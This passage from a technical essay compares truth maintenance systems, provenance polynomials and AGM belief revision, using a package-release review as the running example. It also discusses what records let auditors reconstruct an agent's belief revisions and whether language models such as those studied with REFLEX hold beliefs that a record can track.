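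The finding about the scanner could itself be wrong, for example if someone read an old configuration file. If the agent has entered it as certain, retracting it is slow, because any label in the graph may have lost environments to the nogood and the system has to work out which ones to restore. De Kleer therefore attaches an extra assumption to anything that may later need to be retracted, which here could be f, "this configuration file is the one in use". The nogood is then {a, b, c, f}, and {a, b, c} stays in P's label for anyone who doubts f. To retract the finding, the agent declares f contradictory.

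The same technique lets people challenge an inference. If e is "a clean manual review is enough to rule out known vulnerabilities", N's label becomes {c}, {d, e}. An auditor who thinks the review was too superficial can then reject e while still accepting that the reviewer found nothing.

### Provenance polynomials

Database researchers arrived at much the same calculation from another direction. A database answers a query by combining stored rows, and its users may want to know which rows an answer came from. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, give each row a variable and build an expression for each answer. When the query needs two rows together, they multiply the variables, and when it can reach the same answer in different ways, they add them. For the package review, this gives

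S = a·b

N = c + d

P = a·b·(c + d) = a·b·c + a·b·d.

Each term of the expanded polynomial corresponds to an environment in P's label. If the team withdraws c, setting c to zero leaves a·b·d. If it withdraws a, setting a to zero removes every term.

One of their examples shows why a list of the rows behind an answer is not enough. Two answers both come from the rows r and s, so a flat list gives {r, s} for each. But the polynomial for the first is 2s² + r·s, and for the second it is 2r² + r·s. The term 2s² means that the query can reach the answer in two ways that each use s twice. If s turns out to be unreliable, setting it to zero reduces the first polynomial to zero but leaves 2r² in the second, so only the second answer is still supported.

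The polynomials contain more detail than de Kleer's labels. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) describes how to simplify them in stages. Dropping the coefficients turns 2r² + r·s into r² + r·s. Dropping the exponents gives r + r·s. Treating the result as a logical formula then removes r·s, because r alone is enough. This leaves r, which corresponds to the label {r}. The label is enough for an observer who only needs to know which premises suffice.

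Simplification also handles loops. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) notes that rules which refer back to themselves can produce infinitely many derivations. If l is the build log, the two copies of the release give x = l + y·m and y = x·m. Repeated substitution gives the infinite series x = l + l·m² + l·m⁴ + …. As a logical formula, the series reduces to l, which matches de Kleer's label for x.

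### Other readings of the polynomial

Green and colleagues prove that a system can compute the polynomial once, put in values later, and get the same result as running the query on those values from the start. This holds for any kind of value whose "plus" and "times" obey the usual rules, such as that the order of addition makes no difference.

Setting each premise to 1 and using ordinary arithmetic gives the number of derivations of P. There are two, one through the scan and one through the manual review. If the record contains three separate scan reports, c becomes 3 and the count rises to four. The count does not show whether the scans were independent, so a high count is not necessarily strong evidence.

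For trust levels, "times" is still multiplication, but "plus" means taking the larger value. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) has an example with the levels 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. If these are the levels for a, c and d, and the team trusts b completely, the route through the scan has a level of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the route through the review has 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. P gets the larger value, 0.54. If c were withdrawn, P's level would drop to 0.36.

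If the same figures are the probabilities that the premises are true, and the premises are independent, the probability that at least one of c and d is true is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76. The probability that P has a complete set of true premises is then 0.9 × 0.76 = 0.684. This is not the probability that P is true, because a scan can miss a vulnerability.

Substituting probabilities into the polynomial gives the wrong result when a premise appears twice. Suppose the reviewer signed the review memo with the same key, so that the memo counts only if a holds. The polynomial becomes a·b·(c + a·d), and its second term is a²·b·d. Substituting 0.9 for a makes a² equal to 0.81, which counts the risk of an invalid key twice. The correct value is 0.9, because the key is either valid or not. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* illustrates this with two facts that each have probability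 0.5. A query that uses one of them twice has probability 0.5 and a query that uses both has probability 0.25, but substitution gives 0.25 for both queries. The remedy is to reduce the polynomial to a logical formula and compute that formula's probability.

These polynomials have no counterpart to the out-list, because they have no subtraction. *ProvSQL* (2025), a system that tracks the provenance and probability of data in SQL databases, uses a richer algebra partly for this reason.

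A maintenance system can also update degrees of belief directly. *Towards a General-Purpose Belief Maintenance System* (Falkenhainer, 2013) describes a 1980s design that replaces IN and OUT with amounts of support for and against each proposition. Each justification contributes separately, so when a premise changes, the system subtracts its old contribution and adds the new one. Suppose a clean scan gives N support of 0.9 and a clean review gives it 0.8. Together they give 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. If the team withdraws c, support for N drops to 0.8, as does support for P if S is certain. A team that requires 0.9 to publish would now stop, whereas Doyle's system would keep P IN through d.

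The disadvantage is that the structure of the record affects the numbers. In a loop, a proposition can raise its own support, so Falkenhainer's system does not allow loops. If A supports B and B supports C, adding a direct link from A to C raises the system's confidence in C, even though the link adds no new information. The same link would not change any labels in Doyle's system.

### The cost of listing every set

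Suppose a release bundles k libraries, and the agent clears them one after another. Each library needs a clean scan or a clean manual review, and each step also relies on the step before it. The final verdict then has the polynomial

(c₁ + d₁)·(c₂ + d₂)· … ·(cₖ + dₖ).

Multiplying it out gives one set for each way of choosing the scan or the review for every library. With two libraries there are four minimal sets: {c₁, c₂}, {c₁, d₂}, {d₁, c₂} and {d₁, d₂}. Each further library doubles the number, so k libraries have 2^k sets. None of them contains another, so the system can't delete any. With 20 libraries there are 1,048,576 sets, while the graph needs only 60 justifications, two for each library and one for each step.

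A small change can take just as much computation. If the team accepts the publisher's own audit as a third ground for the first library, the graph gains only one justification, but the label of the final verdict gains 524,288 sets.

De Kleer considers his system practical even with 1,000 assumptions. He argues that most combinations of assumptions are usually contradictory, that small nogoods rule out large numbers of them, and that it is hard to construct a problem that forces the system to consider them all. This is plausible for finding faults, where competing explanations exclude one another, but much less so for a package review, where the scans and manual reviews are supposed to agree. It is ordinary good practice to have two independent checks at every stage, but this makes the labels grow exponentially.

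His program also saves memory by discarding assumptions that can no longer make a difference to the problem solver, typically about 30% of them. An auditor may need those discarded assumptions to reconstruct an old decision.

The cost comes from multiplying the polynomial out, and most questions do not require this. *Provenance Circuits for Trees and Treelike Instances (Extended Version)* (2015) represents provenance as a circuit, in which small operations feed into larger ones and several expressions can share a part. The and-or graph of the package review is already such a circuit. To find out whether a verdict survives, a program can run through it once:

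1. It gives each justification a counter, set to the number of its members.
2. It takes each premise that still holds and lowers the counter of every justification that contains it.
3. When a counter reaches zero, it accepts the conclusion and treats that in the same way as a premise.

After c is withdrawn, the program starts from a, b and d. The counter of {a, b} falls from two to zero, so the program accepts S. The counter of {d} falls from one to zero, so the program accepts N. P follows. The program uses each link at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. The support it finds is also well-founded, because it builds everything up from premises.

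### What an observer can ask of each system

The two systems make different questions easy.

| Question | Doyle's system | De Kleer's system |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system accept P now? | Read P's label | Compare P's label with the premises in force |
| Which justification does it currently rely on? | Stored with each accepted node | It doesn't single one out |
| Would P survive the loss of c? | Withdraw c, update the graph, restore c | Look for a set without c |
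| Which combinations of premises are enough for P? | It doesn't list them; a program has to search for them | Read P's label |
| What follows under two conflicting hypotheses? | Examine one, switch, then examine the other | Examine both side by side |

The current support in Doyle's system can mislead an auditor. The system may show {c} as the support for N only because the scan finished before the review. An auditor who distrusts scanners and stops reading there will think the verdict is weaker than it is. The other justifications are in the record, but the auditor has to ask for them.

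An auditor who has only the graph can still test how redundant a verdict's support is by withdrawing premises and seeing whether the verdict survives. For the 20 libraries, withdrawing one check at a time takes 40 runs and shows that no single check is indispensable. Withdrawing each of the 780 possible pairs of checks finds 20 pairs, one for each library, whose joint failure leaves the verdict unsupported. These tests take little computing, but the method does not scale to every case, because finding the smallest set of failures that would leave a conclusion unsupported is NP-hard in general.

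Sometimes it is enough to follow the arrows forward from the failed premise. This simpler search also takes linear time, and it works without distinguishing joint reasons from alternatives. If every proposition has exactly one justification and there are no out-lists, the search reaches exactly the propositions that have lost their support. In other graphs, any proposition it doesn't reach cannot have changed, provided the search also follows out-list links. When the scan fails, the search reaches N and P but not S, so nobody needs to recheck the signature.

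That makes the forward search suitable for listing verdicts to recheck, but not for withdrawing them automatically. The counters give the exact answer with a similar amount of computation, as long as someone has recorded which reasons belong together. Full labels are worth computing when an observer needs to see every sufficient combination or compare incompatible positions, and when the record doesn't chain together many stages that have alternative grounds. None of these methods determines what to give up when a contradiction can be resolved in several consistent ways. Almeida and Casals observe that the early systems worked in practice but had no systematic theory of which choice would be rational.

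## Choosing which belief to give up, and whether reasons must be stored to choose well

Suppose the team publishes the package, and the registry then takes it down with a notice that it should never have been published, but gives no reason. The agent had accepted P, and P was false, so something P depended on was wrong too. The support graph lists the possible sources of the error but doesn't show which one caused it.

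The agent can derive P from {a, b, c} and from {a, b, d}. This narrows down the possible repairs, because each one has to remove at least one member of each set. Dropping a or b alone is enough. Dropping c breaks only the first set, so d has to go too. Any other selection that breaks both sets contains one of these three, so the minimal repairs are {a}, {b} and {c, d}.

This assumes that the rules of inference are correct. But c and d state only that two checks found nothing, and both can be true of a package with a flaw that neither check caught. The review uses four rules: one leads from a and b to S, one from c to N, one from d to N, and one from S and N to P. If any of these rules could be wrong, there are eight minimal repairs. Four of them give up just one of a, b, the rule for S or the rule for P. The other four block both routes to N by giving up, for each check, either its result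 or the rule that relies on it. One of these keeps all four premises and drops only the two rules leading to N, which is the correct repair if both checks missed a flaw.

The number of repairs can differ greatly from the number of sufficient sets. The final verdict for the release with 20 libraries has 1,048,576 sufficient sets. If only the checks can fail, it has 20 minimal repairs, each of which rejects both checks of one library. Conversely, a verdict with 20 separate grounds, each needing two premises of its own, has 20 sufficient sets and 1,048,576 minimal repairs.

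The smallest repair is not always the one most likely to be correct. As an invented example, suppose that one key in a thousand is invalid, one package in ten has a known vulnerability, and the two checks together miss one vulnerability in fifty. Then one package in 500 is vulnerable and passes both checks, which is twice as common as an invalid key. An agent that changed as little as possible would still conclude that the key is invalid. To choose well, it needs to know how common each error is, which the graph does not record.

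### The AGM theory

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of such choices in 1985, known as AGM after their initials. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set K that contains everything that follows from it, so K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of K's consequences. No real agent could write such a set down, because it is infinite. The philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted it as what someone is committed to accepting given their beliefs, whether or not they have drawn the conclusions.

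The theory has three operations. Below, p and q stand for any statements, and p is unrelated to the verdict P.

- Expansion, K + p, adds p and its consequences and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever is necessary to keep the result consistent.

Revision can be defined from the other two operations by the Levi identity, K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬ means "not". To accept the registry's notice, the agent first contracts by P and then adds ¬P. A rational revision must satisfy six basic postulates.

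| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The agent accepts whatever follows from its new beliefs |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | It accepts the new information |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | It adds nothing beyond what follows from K and p together |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing in K, it gives nothing up |
| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | It contradicts itself only if p does |
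| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K * p = K * q | The wording of p makes no difference |

Two supplementary postulates require that, if q is compatible with K * p, learning p and q together gives the same result as revising by p and then adding q.

These are weak requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) notes that an agent can satisfy them by responding to every contradiction by forgetting everything except the new information. On receiving the notice, such an agent would forget the scan, the review and every other package it had checked. Confirming that a system obeys the postulates therefore doesn't show whether it gave up the right beliefs. Later researchers added postulates that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information. *Belief Revision*, a paper critical of AGM, questions whether listing postulates is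 a fruitful approach.

AGM also describes how to carry out a contraction. The agent finds the maximal subsets of its beliefs that do not imply p, called remainders. If the rules are beyond dispute and the agent considers only the four premises, contracting by P gives three remainders: {b, c, d}, {a, c, d} and {a, b}. Each contains the premises left after one of the minimal repairs. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps the beliefs they have in common. If the function picks only {b, c, d}, the agent gives up a. If {b, c, d} and {a, c, d} tie for best, the agent keeps {c, d} and gives up both a and b. If all three tie, the agent keeps none of the four premises.

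### Ranking beliefs by entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed basing the selection on entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how reluctantly the agent gives them up. Laws of nature, for example, usually rank above single facts because they explain more. The ordering p ≤ q, "p is at most as entrenched as q", has to satisfy five conditions:

- If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- If p implies q, then p ≤ q, because the agent cannot give up q and keep p.
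- A conjunction is as entrenched as its weaker member.
- If K is consistent, the statements outside it are exactly those at the bottom.
- Only logical truths are at the top.

In the previous section, Doyle's system had to give up a or b because the registry had rejected the signature. A system with an entrenchment ordering would give up the less entrenched of the two, or both if they were tied. Doyle's system has no such ranking. It sorts the assumptions behind the contradiction by dependence and considers only those that do not rest on other assumptions. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) compares this sorting to computing an entrenchment ordering. But neither a nor b rests on the other, so both remain candidates after sorting, and the program picks one.

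AGM does not specify where the ordering should come from, and Almeida and Casals list this as an obstacle to building practical systems. Doyle lists plausible criteria, including a belief's specificity, its probability and the authority of its source. People may also favour a belief because it is recent, or because it has stood for a long time. Many such criteria leave some pairs of beliefs unranked, and they can conflict. For example, the manual review may be more recent than the key server's reply but have less authority. Doyle compares merging these criteria into one ranking to combining voters' preferences, for which Kenneth Arrow's theorem suggests no method is fully satisfactory. A designer still has to choose a method, and an observer needs to know which one was chosen.

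### The recovery postulate

AGM has six basic postulates for contraction as well. Five of them are relatively uncontroversial: the result is closed, contains nothing new, no longer implies p unless p is a logical truth, equals K if K did not contain p, and does not depend on the wording of p. The sixth, Recovery, is the most disputed postulate in the theory:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p.

Under Recovery, an agent that gives up p and later accepts it again gets back every belief it lost. Suppose the agent discovers that the folder with the scan report and the review memo belongs to another package. It gives up c and d, and with them the weaker belief that at least one check found nothing. A colleague who saw the right results then confirms that at least one check found nothing but can't remember which. The agent should accept this, and N along with it, without concluding which check was clean. But Recovery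 makes it accept both c and d again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, about someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel.

The problem comes from logical closure. When the agent accepted c, its closed set also came to contain a consequence of c, "if at least one check found nothing, then the scan found nothing". This conditional doesn't help prove that any check found nothing, so a contraction that removes as little as possible leaves it in place. When the colleague confirms that at least one check found nothing, c follows again from the conditional. A similar conditional restores d.

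Dropping Recovery is difficult as long as belief sets are closed. One well-studied alternative, severe withdrawal, keeps q after giving up p only if q is more entrenched than p, so two unrelated beliefs can't each survive the loss of the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. There is at least one of these beliefs that she couldn't give up without also giving up the other.

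The dispute over recovery makes no difference to revision. If the agent learns that p is false, "if p, then q" follows whether or not the contraction kept it. Recovery causes trouble when an agent stops believing something without learning that it is false, as often happens when a source turns out to be unreliable.

### Belief bases

A belief base contains only the propositions that an agent holds independently, not those it derives from them. The bases {p, q} and {p, p → q}, where p → q means "if p, then q", have the same consequences, because q follows from p together with p → q, and p → q follows from q. But if the agent gives up p, {p, q} becomes {q}, while {p, p → q} becomes {p → q}, from which q does not follow.

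Let p be "the scan found nothing" and q be N. One agent has stored N as a separate note, and a second has stored the rule that derives N from the scan. An observer who sees only which statements the agents accept cannot tell them apart until the scan fails, when the first agent still accepts N and the second doesn't. The simulated agents that stored verdicts as separate facts were like the first agent, and they published packages after the key had failed. AGM can represent the difference by giving the two agents the same belief set and different selection functions, but an observer then has to find the dependency in the selection function.

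Recovery does not hold for bases. When the agent discards the folder, its base shrinks from {a, b, c, d} to {a, b}. When the agent then adds "at least one check found nothing" from the colleague's report, neither c nor d returns.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed kernel contraction, which repairs a base directly. A kernel for P is a minimal set of base beliefs that implies P. Here the kernels are {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}, which are also the environments in de Kleer's label for P. An incision function picks at least one member of each kernel for removal.

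An obvious rule is to give up the least entrenched member of each kernel. Suppose the ordering from least to most entrenched is c, a, d, b. The least entrenched member of {a, b, c} is c, and that of {a, b, d} is a, so the agent would give up both, although giving up a is enough. Kernel contraction permits this, but partial meet contraction, the method based on remainders, does not, because the set left over, {b, d}, is not the intersection of any selection of remainders. The agent can correct the mistake by trying to put back each discarded premise. Putting c back does not restore P but putting a back would, so the agent keeps c and gives up only a. An observer who has the ordering therefore also needs to know how the agent applied it.

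The results also depend on how the information is divided into entries. If the base contains a single entry, "the scan and the review both found nothing", instead of separate entries c and d, withdrawing c removes the whole entry. The system then also loses N, although nobody has doubted the review.

Bases have another advantage when information conflicts. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so there is only one inconsistent closed set, the one that contains every statement. A base can hold both the registry's notice and the premises for P while the agent decides what to do, and the agent can then reject the notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this semi-revision, in which the agent adds the new statement, then restores consistency by giving up either that statement or some older beliefs. The Success postulate would not allow the agent to reject the notice, so an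 agent that always followed it would withdraw a release whenever someone sent it a forged notice.

### Repeated revision

AGM describes one change at a time. It uses an ordering to produce a new belief set but does not produce a new ordering to guide the next change. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997:

- DP1: if q implies p, then (K * p) * q = K * q.
- DP2: if q implies ¬p, then (K * p) * q = K * q.
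- DP3: if K * q implies p, then (K * p) * q implies p.
- DP4: if K * q does not imply ¬p, then (K * p) * q does not imply ¬p.

Under DP1, a later, more specific report makes an earlier one redundant. Under DP2, a later report that contradicts an earlier one cancels it. Under DP3, if the agent would accept p after learning q alone, it must also accept p after learning p and then q. DP4 applies the same condition to not rejecting p. All four follow from the idea that learning p may make the situations in which p is true more plausible relative to those in which it is false, but should not change the ranking within either group.

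DP2 can make an agent forget too much. Suppose an agent has no view on which version each check covered. It is told that the scan and the review both covered the current release, and later that the scan did not. The later message contradicts the earlier one as a whole, so DP2 requires the agent to end up believing what it would if it had received only the later one. The agent therefore forgets that the review covered the current release, which nobody has questioned. If the earlier information had arrived as two separate statements, the postulates would not force this loss.

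Almeida and Casals group methods for repeated revision by how much they remember. Some keep no record of how the current beliefs came about, and others keep a full history. Most keep partial information, which influences later revisions but is not enough to undo earlier ones. The methods also differ in how firmly they establish new information. Conservative revision changes the ordering of situations as little as possible. Moderate revision ranks every situation in which the new information is true above every situation in which it is false. Radical revision permanently excludes the situations in which it is false. All three may give an agent the same beliefs when it accepts that a key is valid, but only radical revision would prevent a later revocation notice from ever persuading it otherwise. An observer comparing the agent's belief sets before and after it accepted the key would not see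 this difference.

### Whether a system needs to store its reasons

Repairing a base requires knowing which premises each conclusion depends on. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should keep track of this. On the foundations theory, an agent should hold a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for doing so. On the coherence theory, an agent may hold any belief that fits with its other beliefs, wherever that belief came from. Truth maintenance systems are the usual example of the foundations theory, and AGM of the coherence theory. Nebel (1989) observed that reason maintenance, which AI researchers considered essential, had no counterpart in the theory of belief change.

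One argument against storing reasons comes from psychology experiments, in which people rarely remembered the reasons for their beliefs and often kept a belief after its original evidence had been discredited. Gilbert Harman concluded in *Change in View* (1986) that people do not keep track of how their beliefs are justified. Doyle replies that a useful computer system need not reason as people do, and that people might prefer one that does better. The finding about human memory is irrelevant to a machine built to keep records. It even supports keeping them, since the person who has to explain last month's release may have forgotten why it went out.

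Another objection is that storing reasons takes too much work. Harman (1984) warned against cluttering the mind with trivial explicit beliefs. Gärdenfors (2011), in *The dynamics of belief systems*, first published in 1990, claimed that keeping track of the sources of beliefs takes far more effort than it is worth, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, objects in general to inferring that a method is rational because its rival is too hard. Doyle points out that Gärdenfors doesn't analyze how much effort is needed. With ordinary justifications, updating a reason maintenance system takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved, and usually much less. Updates with out-lists can take exponential time, but so can revision by entrenchment. If the entrenchment ordering captures everything in the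 reasons, keeping it up to date should take about as much work as updating the reasons.

Cheap storage removes most of this objection, and storing reasons is more useful when an outdated verdict could lead to the release of an unsafe package. Recorded dependencies can also reduce the number of checks needed, as they did in the experiment on agent memory. The remaining difficulty is recording the dependencies correctly. Harman's warning about trivial beliefs also applies to machines, because a record of every obvious inference would take longer to read without making it clearer which belief to give up.

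Harman also defended a principle of conservatism, that one may go on fully accepting something unless there is a special reason not to. Doyle shows that a reason maintenance system can follow this policy by giving each belief a justification with an empty in-list and "someone has directly challenged this belief" on the out-list. The belief then stays until someone directly challenges it, even if its original reasons have gone.

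This policy is dangerous for the package review, because the advisory about the revoked key casts doubt on a without mentioning P. It is a special reason to doubt P only for someone who knows that P rests on a. An agent that has not stored its reasons will often fail to recognise when an exception applies, even if the principle is sound. Conservatism is more defensible for beliefs whose reasons were never recorded, since withdrawing all of them would leave the agent with very few beliefs.

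The most serious objection is that an entrenchment ordering already contains the reasons. Gärdenfors illustrates this with Oscar, who wears his hat when it rains. Someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, then gives up the first belief. Their closed belief set contained both "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat" and "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat", because each follows from "it is raining". They cannot keep both, since together they imply that it is raining. If "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat" is more entrenched, the belief about the hat survives. If the other statement is more entrenched, the belief about the hat is given up too, which shows that the rain was the only reason for holding it.

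To generalise this, Gärdenfors considers defining one belief as a reason for another if giving up the first also removes the second. Doyle objects that this fails when a belief has several independent reasons. If either the scan or the manual review is given up, the other still supports N, so the definition counts neither as a reason for N. Gärdenfors noted that the definition can also produce circular reasons. Doyle thinks a better definition based on entrenchment is unlikely, but leaves open whether one approach mathematically includes the other.

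*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* claims to settle that question by proving the two theories mathematically equivalent. This supports Gärdenfors on what an ordering can express in principle. But the ordering would also have to be stored, so an outsider would still depend on a record, and this one would be harder to read than stored reasons. To work out the role of the scan, the outsider would have to compare the ranks of compound statements like the two about Oscar.

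The stored reasons are not enough on their own either. They show that a, b, or c and d together could be at fault, but not which of these the agent should trust least. A system accountable to outsiders should therefore keep both the reasons, which determine the options, and the ordering, which guides the choice between them.

### What a revision entry must contain

For an observer to reconstruct the choice, the system has to record five things when it makes the revision. After the registry's notice, the entry might look like this:

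| Field | Entry | What an observer could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The registry's notice, received on Thursday, about the release published on Tuesday | What prompted the change |
| Conflict | ¬P against P, which follows from {a, b, c} and from {a, b, d} | Why any belief had to go |
| Options | Reject the notice; give up a; give up b; give up c and d; give up a rule or a combination that includes one | Whether the agent overlooked a repair |
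| Ordering | From most to least entrenched: the notice, the rules, b, d, c, a | Why it gave up a and not b |
| Result | a, S and P withdrawn; b, c, d and N kept; ¬P added | What others can still rely on |

The trigger needs both the time the information arrived and the time it applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes revision, in which an agent learns more about the same situation, from updating, in which the situation has changed. If the owner cancelled a sound key on Wednesday, belief a was true on Tuesday and the agent was right to publish. If someone stole the key a month earlier, belief a may already have been false on Tuesday. An entry that only changes belief a from accepted to withdrawn looks the same in both cases.

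An auditor can work out the conflict and the options from the support graph if the system has kept the version in use on Thursday. The auditor could then see if the entry had left out the repair {c, d}. When there are a million options, listing them all is impractical, so the entry should list the ones the agent compared and state how the agent found them.

An auditor cannot recover the ordering from the graph, nor reliably from the result. For any minimal repair, someone can construct an ordering that makes it look correct. Ranking a or b lowest justifies giving up that belief, and ranking c and d below both justifies giving up c and d. An ordering written down after the choice is therefore weak evidence of how the agent made it. The system should record the ordering before the trigger arrives, along with the rules for applying it and breaking ties, and log any later change to it as a separate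 event. The auditor can then apply the recorded ordering to Thursday's graph and compare the outcome with the recorded result. If they differ, either the entry is incomplete or the agent did not follow its own ordering.

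## Whether language models hold and revise beliefs that a record can track

The recorded ordering lets an auditor work out what the agent should have given up on Thursday. In a rule-based program, the record would also settle what the agent believes, because a belief there is only a mark on an entry. But a language model can go on answering as if the key were sound after the record shows *a* as withdrawn. Whether the record is then wrong depends on what it means for a language model to believe something.

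### What "the system believes p" can mean

A belief can be defined as a stored sentence. Under this definition, an agent believes that the signing key is valid if "the signing key is valid" appears in its memory or in the text that a program passes to the model with each request. Anyone with access to the stored text can check whether the sentence is there, but this does not show what the model does with it.

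Belief can also be a disposition, a tendency to answer and act in a certain way. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord et al., 2023) counts a model as believing X if it answers "yes" to "Is X true?". The paper mentions a stricter version, in which the model must also say yes to paraphrases and implications of X. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya et al., 2024) likewise treats a model's output as its beliefs.

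The belief may instead be a pattern in the network's internal values that represents the state of the key and that the network uses whenever an answer depends on that state. Public commitments are different, because the agent takes them on by asserting something or acting on it.

These readings lead to different conclusions when a model contradicts itself. Suppose the team asks "Is the signing key valid?" and the model answers yes. In a fresh session, the team asks "Has the signing key become invalid?" and the model again answers yes.

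| Sense of belief | Does the model believe the key is valid? | How an observer would check |
|---|---|---|
| Stored sentence | Yes, if the sentence is in the store, whatever the model answers | Read the store |
| Answer to a single question | Yes, and it believes the opposite too | Ask once |
| Stable answer across wordings | No, and it does not believe the opposite either | Ask in many wordings |
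| Internal representation | The two answers leave this open | Find the pattern, change it and see whether the answers change |
| Public commitment | It is committed to whichever answers it officially gave; if it gave both, it has to withdraw one | Read what it asserted and did |

The single-answer sense fits badly with belief sets that are closed under logical consequence. A closed set that contained both statements would contain every other statement too, so it could not distinguish this model from one that believes anything. Language models also do not accept everything that follows from their beliefs. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) notes that theories of belief revision typically assume agents that do, which are called logically omniscient.

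The contradiction is less stark if beliefs are recorded as probabilities. If the model gives 0.8 to "valid" and 0.7 to "invalid", the two add up to 1.5 instead of 1, and the excess measures the incoherence. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tracks the probability that a model assigns to the true answer during a game of Twenty Questions, and reports that Qwen3 models struggle to update their beliefs. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) also evaluates how beliefs change as evidence accumulates over several turns. But a probability still applies only to a particular wording of a question, so the problem of paraphrases remains.

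Two contradictory answers also reveal little about what is happening inside the network. The model may represent the key's status once and misread the second question, or it may have two unrelated associations, one for each wording. A conversation that seems consistent is not good evidence of settled beliefs either. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) found that consistent beliefs and superficial consistency are not necessarily linked.

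An observer can write down the whole disposition of a very small network. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) shows that a collection of belief sets can represent everything a network does when its inputs and outputs are all zeros and ones. With n inputs, there are only 2^n cases to cover. Nobody can list every way of asking a language model about a key, so an observer has to sample wordings, and the next one may get a different answer.

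### Belief graphs built by questioning a model

Some researchers have tried to turn these dispositions into a graph. BeliefBank (2021) passed a model's answers to a solver that removed contradictions, but people had to write the constraints. ConCoRD (2022) derived constraints automatically by judging which answers entail one another. Maieutic Prompting (2022) had the model explain its answers but didn't check whether the model accepted the inferences in those explanations. REFLEX, by Kassner and colleagues, generates both the supporting statements and the inferences, and checks them by questioning the model.

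Their opening example is a question about which animal gives live birth, a giraffe or a spider. Asked about each separately, the model accepts both, and is more confident about the spider. REFLEX proceeds as follows:

1. It turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "spiders give live birth".
2. It has the model produce statements that would together imply this one. For the spider these are "a spider is a rodent" and "rodents give live birth".
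3. It asks the model whether each statement is true and whether the inference holds, and stores a confidence for each reply.
4. It adds the negation of every statement, with a constraint that exactly one of the two should be true.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for the new statements, down to a fixed depth, and adds a constraint that favours a single answer to the question.
6. It passes the graph to a constraint solver, which looks for the cheapest way to remove the conflicts.

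Backward chaining means working backwards from an answer to its possible grounds. The finished graphs average more than 350 nodes and 80 constraints. Their arrows look like justifications but work in both directions, so if the system rejects a conclusion, the rejection counts against the premises. In Doyle's system, support travels only from premises to conclusions.

In step 6, the solver finds the repair with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for reversing the model's verdict on a statement equals the model's confidence in that verdict, and the penalty for breaking an inference equals the confidence in that inference.

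For the contradictory answers about the key, suppose, with invented figures, that the model has a confidence of 0.7 that the key is valid, 0.6 that it is invalid, 0.9 that the owner revoked it, and 0.9 that a revoked key is invalid. Accepting both "valid" and "invalid" carries a penalty of 1, and rejecting "valid" carries a penalty of 0.7. Rejecting "invalid" carries a total penalty of 1.5, which is 0.6 for that belief plus 0.9 because the solver must also reject either the revocation or the inference from it. The solver therefore rejects "valid", which has the lowest penalty. If the graph had not included the revocation, the solver would have rejected "invalid" instead.

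Here beliefs are ordered by confidence, which serves as their entrenchment. To repeat the repair, an auditor would also need nine settings that Kassner and colleagues tuned in advance, including some that rescale the raw confidences.

They tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Consistency is the percentage of inferences with accepted premises whose conclusions the system also accepts.

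| Test set | Questions | Consistency: model alone | Consistency: with REFLEX | Accuracy: model alone | Accuracy: with REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

The gain in consistency is unsurprising, since the solver's task is to break as few strongly held inferences as possible. Making the beliefs more consistent barely changed their accuracy. The constraints between statements and their negations contributed most to consistency. When Kassner and colleagues removed these constraints, consistency on the development questions of EntailmentBank fell from 96.1% to 90.4%, compared with 93.8% when they removed the inferences instead. The model evidently often accepted both a statement and its negation.

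An analysis of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong found that the graph lacked a necessary inference in about 30% of them. For example, when asked which organ a human cannot survive losing, the system chose a lung over the liver because it had not generated the fact that a person can live with one lung. About another 30% involved false beliefs that the solver did not correct, such as the model's strong belief that reservoirs always provide fresh water. A reader can spot false beliefs in the graph, but not inferences that are missing from it.

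REFLEX does not change the underlying language model, an 11-billion-parameter system called Entailer. After the repair, the combined system answers that spiders do not give live birth, but Entailer, queried directly, would still answer that they do. Kassner and colleagues claim that the graph faithfully explains the overall system's answer, but make no claim about the reasoning inside the model.

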